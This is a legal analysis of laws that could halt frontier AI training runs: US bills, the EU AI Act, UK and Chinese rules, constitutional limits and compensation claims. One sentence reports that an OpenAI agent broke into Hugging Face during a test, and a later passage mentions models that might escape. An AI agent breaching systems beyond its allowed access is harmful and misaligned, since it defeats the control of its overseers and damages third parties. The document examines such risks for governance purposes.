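Section 8 would make a treaty harder to enforce. If Congress later passed an implementing act that did not mention the section, a developer would argue that the act authorised no halt. Congress can override its earlier statutes, but judges try to reconcile two acts before concluding that the later one displaces the earlier. A President who relied on the treaty alone would be in a weaker legal position than today, because Congress would have expressly denied him the power to order a halt.

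### Three ways to add an international finding

Congress could amend section 8 in a few lines to connect it to a treaty. The amendment would have to cover any training run that the international body names, whatever its size or stage, and specify what effect the finding has. There are at least three possible effects.

The law could require the Secretary to consider the finding as evidence and publish a decision on it within, for example, 48 hours. This version would be the easiest to pass and to defend in court, and the other parties to the treaty would at least learn the reasons for a refusal. But the Secretary could still refuse on day 42 to stop the training run, which would then finish on day 90.

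Under a rebuttable presumption, the finding would count as proof of an imminent catastrophic risk unless the developer showed at the hearing that it was wrong. The Secretary could therefore act on day 41 without American tests. The presumption would not require the Secretary to act, so Congress would also have to require a provisional order within 24 hours. The Secretary would then have until day 86 to decide whether the developer's evidence disproved the finding.

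If the finding were a binding trigger, the Secretary would have to serve the order at once and keep it in force until the international body withdrew the finding. The 45-day and 90-day limits could not apply, and neither could the Secretary's duty to lift an order when he thinks the risk has passed. The hearing would cover little more than whether the order matched the finding. Only this version guarantees that the United States complies, but it is also the most exposed to a legal challenge over delegation.

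The presumption with a mandatory first order seems the best fit for this bill, which already provides for a short halt followed by an argument. An American official would remain accountable for the result. The drawback is that the United States might lift a halt that the treaty still required. The treaty would therefore have to allow a government to do that on published evidence, or the other parties would have reason to see the arrangement as an escape clause.

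### Two other bills in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to remain technically able to shut down their systems and report certain incidents within 15 days. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum.

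This bill would not cover the hypothetical training run. It covers a system only if training cost more than $100 million in computing and, where the operator offers it to others, if it earned at least $500 million in the previous year. It is also meant for systems offered to third parties, and a model still in training has no customers. The power to suspend depends on an incident outside structured testing, whereas an international finding might rest entirely on tests. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

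If Congress passed both bills as they stand, they could conflict. Unless the Kill Switch Act referred to section 8, a developer could argue that the exclusivity clause barred Homeland Security from ordering a shutdown over an imminent catastrophic risk.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, would pause training above 10^25 operations until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. It would also permanently ban "artificial superintelligence". Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers a system capable of planning and carrying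 out the disempowerment of humanity.

Under this bill, no frontier run could lawfully begin during the pause, so there would be no run to halt on day 40. After the pause, the agency would monitor models "at all stages of the lifecycle", which includes training, and would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", presumably the loss of the federal charter that the bill would require.

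Sanders and Casar's bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, but it would not give findings under those agreements legal force in the US. A finding would still matter more under this bill than under section 8, because the bill bans a kind of system outright, and evidence that a model was of that kind would be evidence of a crime.

### After the November 2026 elections

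Congress had enacted none of the three bills by early December. On 2 December, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described the states as acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation. The FRONTIER Act was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The Kill Switch Act was before the Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the session ended. Any bill not enacted before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

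The Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put their majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. That helps Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-ranking post. But 56 senators are too few to overcome a filibuster, which takes 60, and neither majority is close to the two-thirds needed to override a veto by President Trump. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects the Democrats to press for frontier safety laws but considers the laws' scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

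Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. The July text would stop states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. On 19 November she published a summary, but not the text, of a new version that would let stricter state laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The reported changes concern state law, incident reports and audits of AI systems that help build their successors, so Section 8 may return in much the same form. The sponsors could add a clause on international findings when they reintroduce the bill.

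### The EU AI Act

The European Union already has a power to take a general-purpose AI model off the market. The European Commission has been able to enforce this part of the EU AI Act since 2 August 2026. It would normally proceed in four steps:

1. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level.
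2. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate the model and demand access to it, including to its source code.
3. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask the provider to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation has revealed. It may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

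The scientists could base an alert on an international finding, much as an American verifier could base a referral on one, but neither they nor the Commission would have to act. The Commission must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before making its request. Unless the Commission treated the matter as urgent, a finding on day 40 would lead to a request around day 54, even if no time were spent on an evaluation.

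Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The three strongest measures in Article 93 (restriction, withdrawal and recall) also assume that the model is already on offer. The Commission therefore could not use them to stop a company from training an unreleased model in the EU.

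The EU AI Act arguably reaches training too. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main pre-training run. A provider that intends to sell the model in Europe therefore has reason to manage its risks during training. But a duty to manage risks is much weaker than an order to stop, and a court would have to reconcile this argument with the plain words of Article 2(8).

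The Commission could still warn the developer on day 40 that it would keep the finished model off the European market. That might persuade a company that depended on European customers to stop. It would have little effect on a developer that wanted the model for its own research, because the Act's preamble suggests that purely internal use generally does not count as placing a model on the market. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because it expressly covers development and internal use. The EU could close the gap by adding an exception to Article 2(8) for any training run named in an international finding and requiring the Commission to order the halt.

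### The states, China and the United Kingdom

No American state appears to have given an official the power to halt a training run. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to build in a means of full shutdown before training, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on disclosure and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 seems to do the same, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists it with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as a closely related statute.

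States might still be able to give a regulator the power to suspend an AI model if the FRONTIER Act passed in its July form, because its exclusivity clause binds only federal officials and its ban on state rules does not mention emergency halts. The Act would, however, prevent a state from requiring a safety licence before training begins.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI let officials suspend a service, but they do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. This leaves the same gap as Article 2(8), although the Chinese government has many informal ways to make a company stop.

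The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models, and its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with the developers. Ministers might be able to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make emergency regulations with nearly the force of an act of Parliament if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare and existing law may not be enough. They could halt a run in Britain on day 41 if they were satisfied that the finding described such a threat. Parliament would have to approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them, and they would lapse on day 71 unless ministers made new ones. No government has yet used this power, even during the Covid-19 pandemic. A developer's executives could face no more than three months in prison for breaching the regulations.

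## Constitutional limits on acting upon an international body's finding

If Congress amended the FRONTIER Act so that an international finding halted training automatically, a developer notified on day 41 would probably sue on day 42. It would first invoke the nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may not hand anyone else the federal legislative power that Article I of the Constitution gives only to Congress. Continuing a training run that was lawful on day 39 would be an offence on day 41 because of an international body's decision. Congress would not have considered the model being trained, and American voters could not remove the officials who made the decision.

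The developer could add that some of those officials answer to governments whose countries have their own AI companies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry, partly because those producers' interests often conflicted with those of the firms they bound. The developer might also cite the Appointments Clause, which governs how people who exercise significant authority under US law are appointed. The international body's evaluators would not have been appointed that way.

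### Laws that wait for an event

The government would reply that Congress had made the law itself and had left others only to establish a fact. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *The Brig Aurora* (1813). In 1810 Congress had provided that if Britain or France stopped violating American neutral trade and the other did not follow within three months, a trade ban would revive against the other. The President was to proclaim that the first country had stopped. James Madison accepted a French assurance and issued the proclamation, and officials later seized British goods aboard the *Aurora*. The owner objected that this gave a proclamation the force of law, but the Court saw no reason why Congress could not revive a law conditionally. France had in fact continued to seize American ships, so the finding that triggered the ban was at best premature.

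*Field v. Clark* (1892) concerned a tariff act that let in sugar, coffee and hides free of duty. The President had to suspend the exemption for any country whose duties on American goods he found "unequal and unreasonable". The Court declared that Congress cannot delegate legislative power, but held that this act did not do so, because the President only determined whether the event that triggered Congress's own decision had occurred. Two justices disagreed on that point, and whether a duty is "unreasonable" is hard to treat as a purely factual question.

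In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let the President adjust tariffs to equalise production costs at home and abroad, because Congress had given him an "intelligible principle" to follow.

An American president made the determination in all three cases, so none of them settles whether a foreign body may make it. A closer precedent involves the Lacey Act, which makes it a crime to trade in wildlife taken in breach of foreign law. In *United States v. Rioseco* (1988), a fisherman convicted over a catch from Bahamian waters argued that Congress had let the Bahamas write American criminal law, and a federal appeals court rejected the argument. But the Bahamas was regulating fishing in its own waters, whereas the AI body would be judging an American company's conduct in the United States.

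These cases give a finding the most protection when it resembles a fact, such as "The model completed this test without human help." A finding that "the model poses an unacceptable risk", the standard that Scholefield and colleagues propose, leaves much more to judgment. If the body could lower the trigger itself, it would be changing the rule and not just applying it. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow this by letting the technical body's head temporarily lower the FLOP thresholds.

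### Outside advice after Consumers' Research

The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) offers a safer route, through a US agency. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telecommunications companies pay a share of their revenue into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools and hospitals. A private company owned by an association of carriers estimates how much the fund will need, and the FCC then sets the rate. A consumer group argued that Congress had given its power to the FCC, which had then given it to the private company.

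The Court rejected both claims by six votes to three. It held that Congress had done enough by stating the policy and the limits of the FCC's authority. The company only gave advice, because its figures could not take effect "without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given". The Court also rejected the lower court's theory that two lawful delegations can add up to an unlawful one. An American agency could therefore adopt every international finding it received without losing its authority, as long as it was free to refuse.

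The developer would point out two differences. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and forbids it to make policy, but no US agency could control an international body in that way. The FCC also reviewed the company's figures before applying the rule that "deemed" the rate approved after 14 days. A statute that made a finding binding unless the agency objected within 48 hours, like the European rule on foreign airworthiness directives, would lack that earlier review. The statute should therefore require the agency's signature before a finding becomes binding.

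The three dissenters wanted a stricter test, at least for taxes. The Cato Institute argues that none of the Court's precedents prevents it from striking down another delegation in future. The Court might be tempted to strike down a statute that let foreign officials stop a domestic business.

### The scholars' disagreement

Critics and defenders of international delegation agree more than those labels suggest. Curtis Bradley holds that the Constitution limits delegations to international bodies as it limits domestic ones. Julian Ku, in Opinio Juris' *Bradley Book Symposium* (2013), agrees and thinks that non-self-execution can resolve most cases, though not all. Under non-self-execution, an international decision has no domestic effect until Congress or the President gives it one, and they can be held responsible for doing so. A statute that automatically made a finding against AI training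 binding would be one of the hard cases, because Congress would have removed that step.

Daugirdas (2013), in the same symposium, emphasises Bradley's more reassuring conclusion that the problems are usually less serious once one looks at the legislation, court decisions and practice surrounding a delegation. Her example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for international inspections of private American property. Congress required a warrant from a US judicial officer whenever the owner of a private site refuses consent. A comparable safeguard for AI would be a prompt hearing before an American judge.

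McGinnis (2009), in *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation*, warns that international officials work less openly than domestic ones, that American voters cannot control them, and that undemocratic governments may influence them. He would allow delegation to international bodies, but only through a treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate. The North American Free Trade Agreement created panels, drawn from two countries, that issue binding rulings on whether US officials correctly applied American anti-dumping law. By McGinnis's standard these panels may be unconstitutional, because Congress approved the agreement by ordinary legislation.

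Edward Swaine, who defended international delegations in a 2004 article, doubted that a decision's domestic force matters so much, since purely international obligations also influence what the United States does. McGinnis replies that many foreign acts influence the United States without being law there. That distinction determines whether a developer is bound. The supermajority McGinnis proposes would not satisfy every objection, but it would give the Senate a clear occasion to accept or refuse the delegation.

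### Automatic effect or adoption by an official

If the finding binds developers by itself, the government would have to defend the statute as a law that takes effect when a specified event occurs. But no American official would determine whether the event had occurred, as President Madison had to under the trade law upheld in *The Brig Aurora*. The D.C. Circuit's doubts in *NRDC v. EPA* about treating international decisions as domestic law would apply in full.

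If the statute lets the Commerce Secretary accept or reject the finding, it is fairly safe from a nondelegation challenge under *Consumers' Research*, but the United States might violate the treaty if the Secretary rejects the finding.

Congress could also require the Secretary to adopt any finding that meets stated conditions, much as 21 U.S.C. § 811(d) does for drugs. The Secretary's signature would hardly be a "say-so" if he could not withhold it, so the government would also have to rely on *Field*. The government's case would be stronger if the Secretary first had to verify something that matters. For example, he could check within a day whether the body used the agreed test and whether the run named in the finding is the one in Texas.

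The power should go to the Secretary rather than to an independent commission. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority in *Consumers' Research*, wrote separately that delegations to agencies outside the President's control raise substantial constitutional questions. He also thought the nondelegation doctrine plays a smaller part in national security and foreign policy, but he based that view on the President's own constitutional powers, which an international body does not have.

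### Old statutes and major questions

An agency relying on an existing statute would instead face the major questions doctrine, under which courts presume that Congress has not let an agency decide a matter of great economic or political significance unless the statute clearly says so. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal under an old section of the Clean Air Act. A post for the Yale Journal on Regulation suggests that the Court felt no need to tighten the nondelegation test because of this doctrine and the end of judicial deference to agencies' readings of statutes.

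Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, have no doubt that a federal scheme for approving AI models would raise a major question. They also think the Defense Production Act is too risky a basis for such a scheme. The government could reply that halting one training run affects one company, while the plan in *West Virginia* would have reshaped an industry. This distinction is reasonable for the first halt but weaker if the agency claims the same power over every frontier developer.

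Kavanaugh maintained in 2025 that the major questions doctrine does not belong in national security or foreign policy. In the 2026 tariff case, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, three justices in the majority applied it to a foreign-affairs statute, and he dissented. An official who relies on an old law on day 40 therefore cannot count on the treaty to make up for vague wording in that law. A new act that expressly authorises halts to domestic training would avoid this problem.

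### A halt before the hearing

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away property or liberty without due process of law, which usually means notice and a hearing first, though emergencies are an exception. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required inspectors to stop a mine at once if it posed an immediate danger to the public or threatened imminent and significant environmental harm. The law gave inspectors objective criteria, and an operator who asked for temporary relief had to get an answer within five days. The Court accepted that inspectors would sometimes be wrong. On that timetable, a developer ordered to stop on day 41 could ask for relief that day and would have an answer by day 46.

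The timing of the hearing is therefore unlikely to invalidate a halt, but its scope is a harder question. *Bell v. Burson* (1971) concerned a Georgia law that suspended the licences of uninsured drivers involved in accidents unless they posted security, without letting them dispute fault. The Court held that because liability was central to the scheme, the state had to consider whether the driver was likely to be liable. A developer would argue that if a halt is based on danger, the developer must be allowed to dispute that danger.

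The government would cite *Connecticut Department of Public Safety v. Doe* (2003). A convicted sex offender wanted a hearing to show that he was no longer dangerous before the state put him on a public register. The Court refused because the register depended only on his conviction, which he had already had a chance to contest in criminal court. If an AI statute depended only on the existence of a finding, whether the developer was now safe would arguably be irrelevant too. But the argument would work for AI only if the international body had given the developer the evidence and a fair chance to answer it.

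### Training, code and free speech

Developers would also claim that a halt restricts speech. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program that US export rules treated as a munition. In 1999, a federal appeals panel held that the program's source code, the version programmers read, was protected speech and that the export licensing rule was an unlawful prior restraint (a restriction imposed before publication). The court withdrew that opinion so it could rehear the case, but never reheard it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected but said courts should also weigh what the code can do.

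Both men wanted to show their code to other people, whereas a training run executes code to adjust billions of numbers and shows nothing to anyone. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which instruct a machine. The developer's best answer is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court treated the creation of information as speech. The developer could add that the finished model would produce text that people have a right to read. Courts have nevertheless often upheld limits on what software does, including limits on programs that break copy protection.

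How strictly a court reviewed the halt would depend largely on the reason for it. If the finding concerned the model's ability to attack computer networks, a court would probably treat the halt as a rule about function and ask only whether it served an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. If the finding concerned the model's written instructions for making a pathogen, a court might treat the halt as a rule about content and require a compelling reason and a narrow order. The government could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which allowed it to ban even training in law for terrorist groups without proof of an imminent attack.

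The Constitution protects publication much more strongly than computation. To block publication, the government may have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm, the test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. A federal judge did stop a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the restrictions on research into training methods would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge than the pause orders. Congress should put the two in separate sections so that a judge could strike down one without the other.

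### Bond and Congress's power to implement treaties

In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that protected migratory birds under a treaty with Britain, although lower courts had struck down a similar law passed before the treaty. The decision established that a valid treaty can let Congress legislate where it otherwise could not. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used the statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention against a Pennsylvania woman who had smeared irritant chemicals on the car and mailbox of her husband's lover. The Court threw out the conviction because Congress had not clearly extended the statute to such a local crime. Three justices would have limited Congress's power itself, but the majority did not overrule *Holland*.

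An AI statute has little need of *Holland*, because Congress can probably regulate frontier training under its power over interstate commerce. Such training is a commercial activity that uses chips, electricity and investment from many states. *Bond* is mainly another reason to state plainly that the act covers private training within the United States. *Holland* also would not cure a delegation or free-speech problem, since a treaty cannot authorise what the Constitution forbids. According to FindLaw's summary of *Medellín*, an agreement to obey an international ruling must be "consistent with the Constitution".

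### Designs from least to most exposed

The main options for Congress, from the safest in court to the riskiest, are roughly these:

1. **The finding is evidence.** The Secretary decides for himself under a new act with clear criteria, which fits *Consumers' Research* closely.
2. **The finding creates a rebuttable presumption.** *Hodel* supports the brief mandatory halt at the start, and the developer's hearing answers *Bell*.
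3. **The Secretary must adopt a valid finding.** *Field* helps if he has real conditions to check. The developer's inability to contest the danger in the United States is the weak point.
4. **The finding binds by itself.** The theory is the same, but no American official stands between the body and the company. Senate approval of the treaty by two-thirds would meet McGinnis's objection.
5. **Changes to the trigger also bind by themselves.** The international body would then be writing the rule, which *The Brig Aurora* and *Field* do not support. Congress should let the Secretary adopt such changes instead.
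6. **An official relies on an old statute.** The major questions doctrine could defeat the halt before a court reached any of the other arguments.

Congress can also include a fallback in case a court strikes down part of a statute. When it made the trade panels' rulings binding, it provided that the President could accept the rulings himself if a court struck down that arrangement. An AI statute could likewise make findings bind automatically and let the Secretary adopt them by order if a court strikes down the automatic effect. A developer that won its constitutional case might then be ordered to halt again the same day.

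## Compensation claims by developers whose training is halted

A developer that fails to overturn a halt can obey it and still sue for compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires the federal government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, and a severe enough regulation can count as a taking. The Congressional Research Service's *Takings Claims in DeVillier v. Texas Awash in Procedural Matters* explains that such claims generally go to the Court of Federal Claims. The lawsuit would probably last for years and would not restart the training. But officials may hesitate to order a halt if they expect the government to owe hundreds of millions of dollars.

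### Seizing property and restricting its use

A government that seizes or occupies property, even briefly, has made a physical taking and must pay for it, however good its reasons. During the Second World War, the US government took over coal mines to avert a strike, and the Supreme Court later required it to compensate a mine owner for operating losses.

A regulation that leaves the owner in possession is usually harder to challenge. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a state law stopped a man from building on two beachfront lots he had bought two years earlier for $975,000. The Supreme Court held that a regulation that removes all economically beneficial use of land is a total taking, for which the state must pay unless existing property law already ruled out that use. A regulation that causes a 95% loss does not count as a total taking.

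For lesser restrictions, courts use the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which the owner of Grand Central Terminal failed to win compensation after the city refused to let it build an office tower above the terminal. Courts weigh three factors: the regulation's economic impact, how far it upsets the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action (Congressional Research Service, 2005).

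If officials took control of the developer's data centre, that might count as a physical taking, but an order to stop the run would only restrict what the developer does with its computers. The closest precedent is *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958). From October 1942 to mid-1945, the War Production Board ordered gold mines to stay closed so that their workers and equipment could go to mines that mattered more to the war. The Supreme Court found no taking, because the government had never taken possession of the mines. But the Court also stressed the demands of war, which the government could not rely on in peacetime.

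### A worked example

All the figures here are invented. The 90-day run costs $5 million a day, of which $4 million is for chips and buildings that cost the same when they are idle. The data centre is worth $6 billion. After running costs, the finished model would earn $2 million a day for one year, until newer models replaced it.

The table compares a 45-day suspension, the longest provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, with a permanent halt in which the developer must also delete the weights. After a permanent halt, the developer needs 30 days to find another use for the chips.

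| Loss | 45-day suspension | Permanent halt, weights deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost: 40 days of training at $5 million | 0 | $200 million |
| Idle chips at $4 million a day | $180 million | $120 million |
| Lost earnings at $2 million a day | $90 million | $730 million |
| Total | $270 million | $1,050 million |

Just compensation is normally the market value of the property taken, not everything the owner lost, so a court would not award these totals. In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), the Supreme Court excluded lost future profits and damage to the owner's business. If the suspension were a taking, the developer could expect roughly the rental value of the idle chips, or $180 million.

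If the deletion were a taking, the court would ask what a buyer would have paid for the partly trained model on day 40. The buyer would expect earnings of $730 million but would have to spend $250 million on the remaining fifty days, so the model would be worth at most $480 million. The developer could not add the $200 million it had already spent, because that money produced the model the buyer would be paying for. A buyer who knew that a finding might stop the run would offer less.

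### The 45-day suspension under *Penn Central*

The developer would want the court to look only at the 45 days, because its loss of use during that time is total. Landowners made this argument to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). A regional agency had stopped almost all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan to keep the lake clear. The owners claimed that the agency had taken all of those 32 months. The Court held by six votes to three that judges must consider the property as a whole, including its future, because otherwise every delay over a building permit would be a taking. On that approach, the suspension costs the developer $180 million on a $6 billion data centre, or 3%.

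The developer has a good reply, because an AI model does not keep its value the way land does. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that land recovers its value as soon as a ban ends, and the trial court had found that buyers at Lake Tahoe waited 25 years on average before they built. If the halt lasted a year, newer models might leave the halted one with no commercial value.

Chris Paradissiotis, a Cypriot executive, suffered a total loss of this kind and received no compensation. He held options to buy 2,250 shares in an American company and had become a director of a firm that the Libyan government controlled. In 1991 the US Treasury froze his assets under its sanctions on Libya. It refused his repeated requests for a licence to use or sell the options, which expired in March 1997. In *Paradissiotis v. United States* (2002), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal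 Claims, found no taking. It reasoned mainly that valid national security measures often destroy the value of contracts without creating a right to compensation, and that sanctions would achieve little if their targets could recover their losses from the government. Paradissiotis could also foresee the risk, because he had joined the Libyan-controlled firm four years after the sanctions began.

The first reason is weaker against a developer with no link to a hostile state. It may still help the government, because courts have also refused compensation to ordinary companies in emergencies. The Congressional Research Service (2001) gives the example of an oil producer that the government ordered to sell to a particular refiner during the Arab oil embargo.

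The second reason depends on when Congress legislates. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker challenged EPA's plan to disclose its test data and use them to assess rivals' products. The U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, but that the company's expectations depended on the law in force when it submitted each set of data. It had a possible claim only for data submitted from 1972 to 1978, when a statute guaranteed confidentiality. Similarly, a developer that began its run after Congress had passed an AI halt law would have little ground for a claim. Its claim would be much stronger if Congress passed the law on day 39 of the run.

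A halt discloses no trade secrets, but under *Monsanto* an agency might owe compensation if it gave a developer's training methods to foreign evaluators for the tests behind a finding. Congress could avoid this by specifying, before any training run begins, what the agency may share.

The government would argue that the character of the action favors it because the halt protects public safety. The developer would answer that the halt singled it out, whereas the Tahoe ban covered a whole region. That objection would be much weaker if the statute applied the same trigger to every developer. On balance, the government would very probably win a case over a 45-day suspension. Its position would be weaker after a year, since Stevens allowed that longer moratoria might deserve "special skepticism". Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, doubted that the label "temporary" meant much. By his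 count, the Tahoe owners had been unable to build for almost six years, while the "permanent" ban in *Lucas* had lasted less than two.

### Bump stocks and the deletion of model weights

An order to delete the weights would be riskier for the government, as litigation over bump stocks suggests. These attachments let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. After a gunman used them to kill 58 people in Las Vegas in 2017, the federal firearms bureau (ATF) classified them as machine guns, which Congress had banned in 1986. Owners had until March 2019 to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in.

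Roy McCutchen and a gun shop destroyed their bump stocks after the federal government classified them as machine guns, then sought compensation. They lost in the Federal Circuit's *McCutchen v. United States* (2021). The court held that they had never had a right to keep the devices against a valid reading of the machine-gun ban, which was older than the devices. It stressed that the ban specifically described how a weapon fires. A law that merely set a broad goal might not have limited their property in this way. An AI statute that defines banned models by a test result would therefore protect the government from compensation claims better than one that bans "dangerous" models.

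The court in *McCutchen* had accepted that ATF's rule was valid, but the Supreme Court held in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) that it was not, which revived the compensation claims. Slide Fire, which held the patents on bump stocks, had destroyed more than 85,000 of the devices. It valued them at $350 to $1,200 each, or about $30 million to $102 million in total. The government argued that it had not physically taken anything because its officials had seized nothing. In *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2026), a judge of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims rejected that argument and let the company pursue its claims over the devices, the cost of destroying them and its patents. He treated the ban as permanent, although it had lasted only about five years, because ATF had intended it to last and had not merely paused sales to study the question. The ruling is preliminary, so Slide Fire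 has won no money yet, and the Federal Circuit could still disagree.

The government can also face a compensation claim over an order that was unlawful. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the CDC barred landlords from evicting many tenants, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban. According to Jenner & Block's *Federal Circuit Denies Rehearing in Takings Case on Eviction Moratorium*, the landlords' claim first failed because a judge thought an unauthorised order could not be a taking. The Federal Circuit revived the claim in 2024, and the government later abandoned its attempt to take the case to the Supreme Court (Poist 2025, *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry’s Moratorium Lawsuit Win*). If an official halted a training run under an old statute, the government might lose in court and then face a claim for compensation.

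If an official ordered the weights deleted, the developer would cite Slide Fire's case. The government would cite *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), in which the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down cedar trees without paying for them because they carried a disease that was killing nearby apple orchards. The comparison is fair if the finding is right, but if the finding is wrong, the deletion cannot be undone. The order should first require the developer to seal the weights and keep them offline. The developer would then still own them, and the government could argue that it had restricted their use without taking them. Congress could reserve deletion for a model that might be stolen or escape, and pay the developer the model's market value if the finding later proved mistaken.

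### Germany's nuclear exit

German law can require compensation even when the state has not expropriated anything. In late 2010, parliament extended the lives of the country's nuclear plants by an average of twelve years. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government had the oldest plants shut down for three months. That summer, parliament reversed the extension and set a closing date for every plant.

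E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the law. On 6 December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of it, holding that it was not an expropriation because the state had acquired no property. Parliament could limit the use of a high-risk technology, but it had to provide a remedy for two kinds of loss. The first was electricity that RWE and Vattenfall were entitled to generate under a 2002 law but no longer had time to produce. The second was investment that companies had made between October 2010 and March 2011 in reliance on the extension.

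In 2020 the same court rejected Parliament's first attempt at a remedy. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.43 billion: €1.425 billion to Vattenfall, €880 million to RWE, €80 million to EnBW and €42.5 million to E.ON.

A developer halted in Germany could use the reasoning about investment if it had started training in reliance on a government licence. With the invented figures, its claim would start with the $200 million it had spent by day 40. The Italian manufacturers in *FIAMM* had received no such assurance, and they got no compensation from the EU. A German licence should therefore state that it lapses if there is an international finding that training must stop.

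The three-month shutdown of German nuclear plants in 2011 resembles a provisional halt. RWE sued at once, and the courts held the order against its Biblis plant unlawful, partly because the regulator had not heard the company first. E.ON complied without challenging the order and later claimed about €380 million in damages. A court in Hanover dismissed the claim in 2016 because E.ON should have contested the order first. An AI statute could adopt the same rule, barring a developer that skipped the prompt hearing from suing years later for the cost of the halt.

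### Who can bring an investment claim

Vattenfall had a second route to compensation because it belongs to the Swedish state. In 2012 it brought an investment arbitration against Germany under the Energy Charter Treaty, claiming about €4.7 billion. In such a case, arbitrators decide whether a government has broken its treaty promises to foreign investors, and can order it to pay damages. The 2021 settlement ended the arbitration before the tribunal reached a decision. The European Court of Justice has since held that EU law does not allow a company from one member state to bring a case under this treaty against another member state.

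Most investment treaties contain two promises that a developer whose training is halted could invoke. The state must compensate investors for expropriation, including measures that have the same effect as a seizure. It must also give them fair and equitable treatment, which rules out arbitrary or grossly unfair conduct and, in many tribunals' view, protects expectations that the government created. Some treaties limit this second promise to the minimum standard in customary international law, which is harder to breach.

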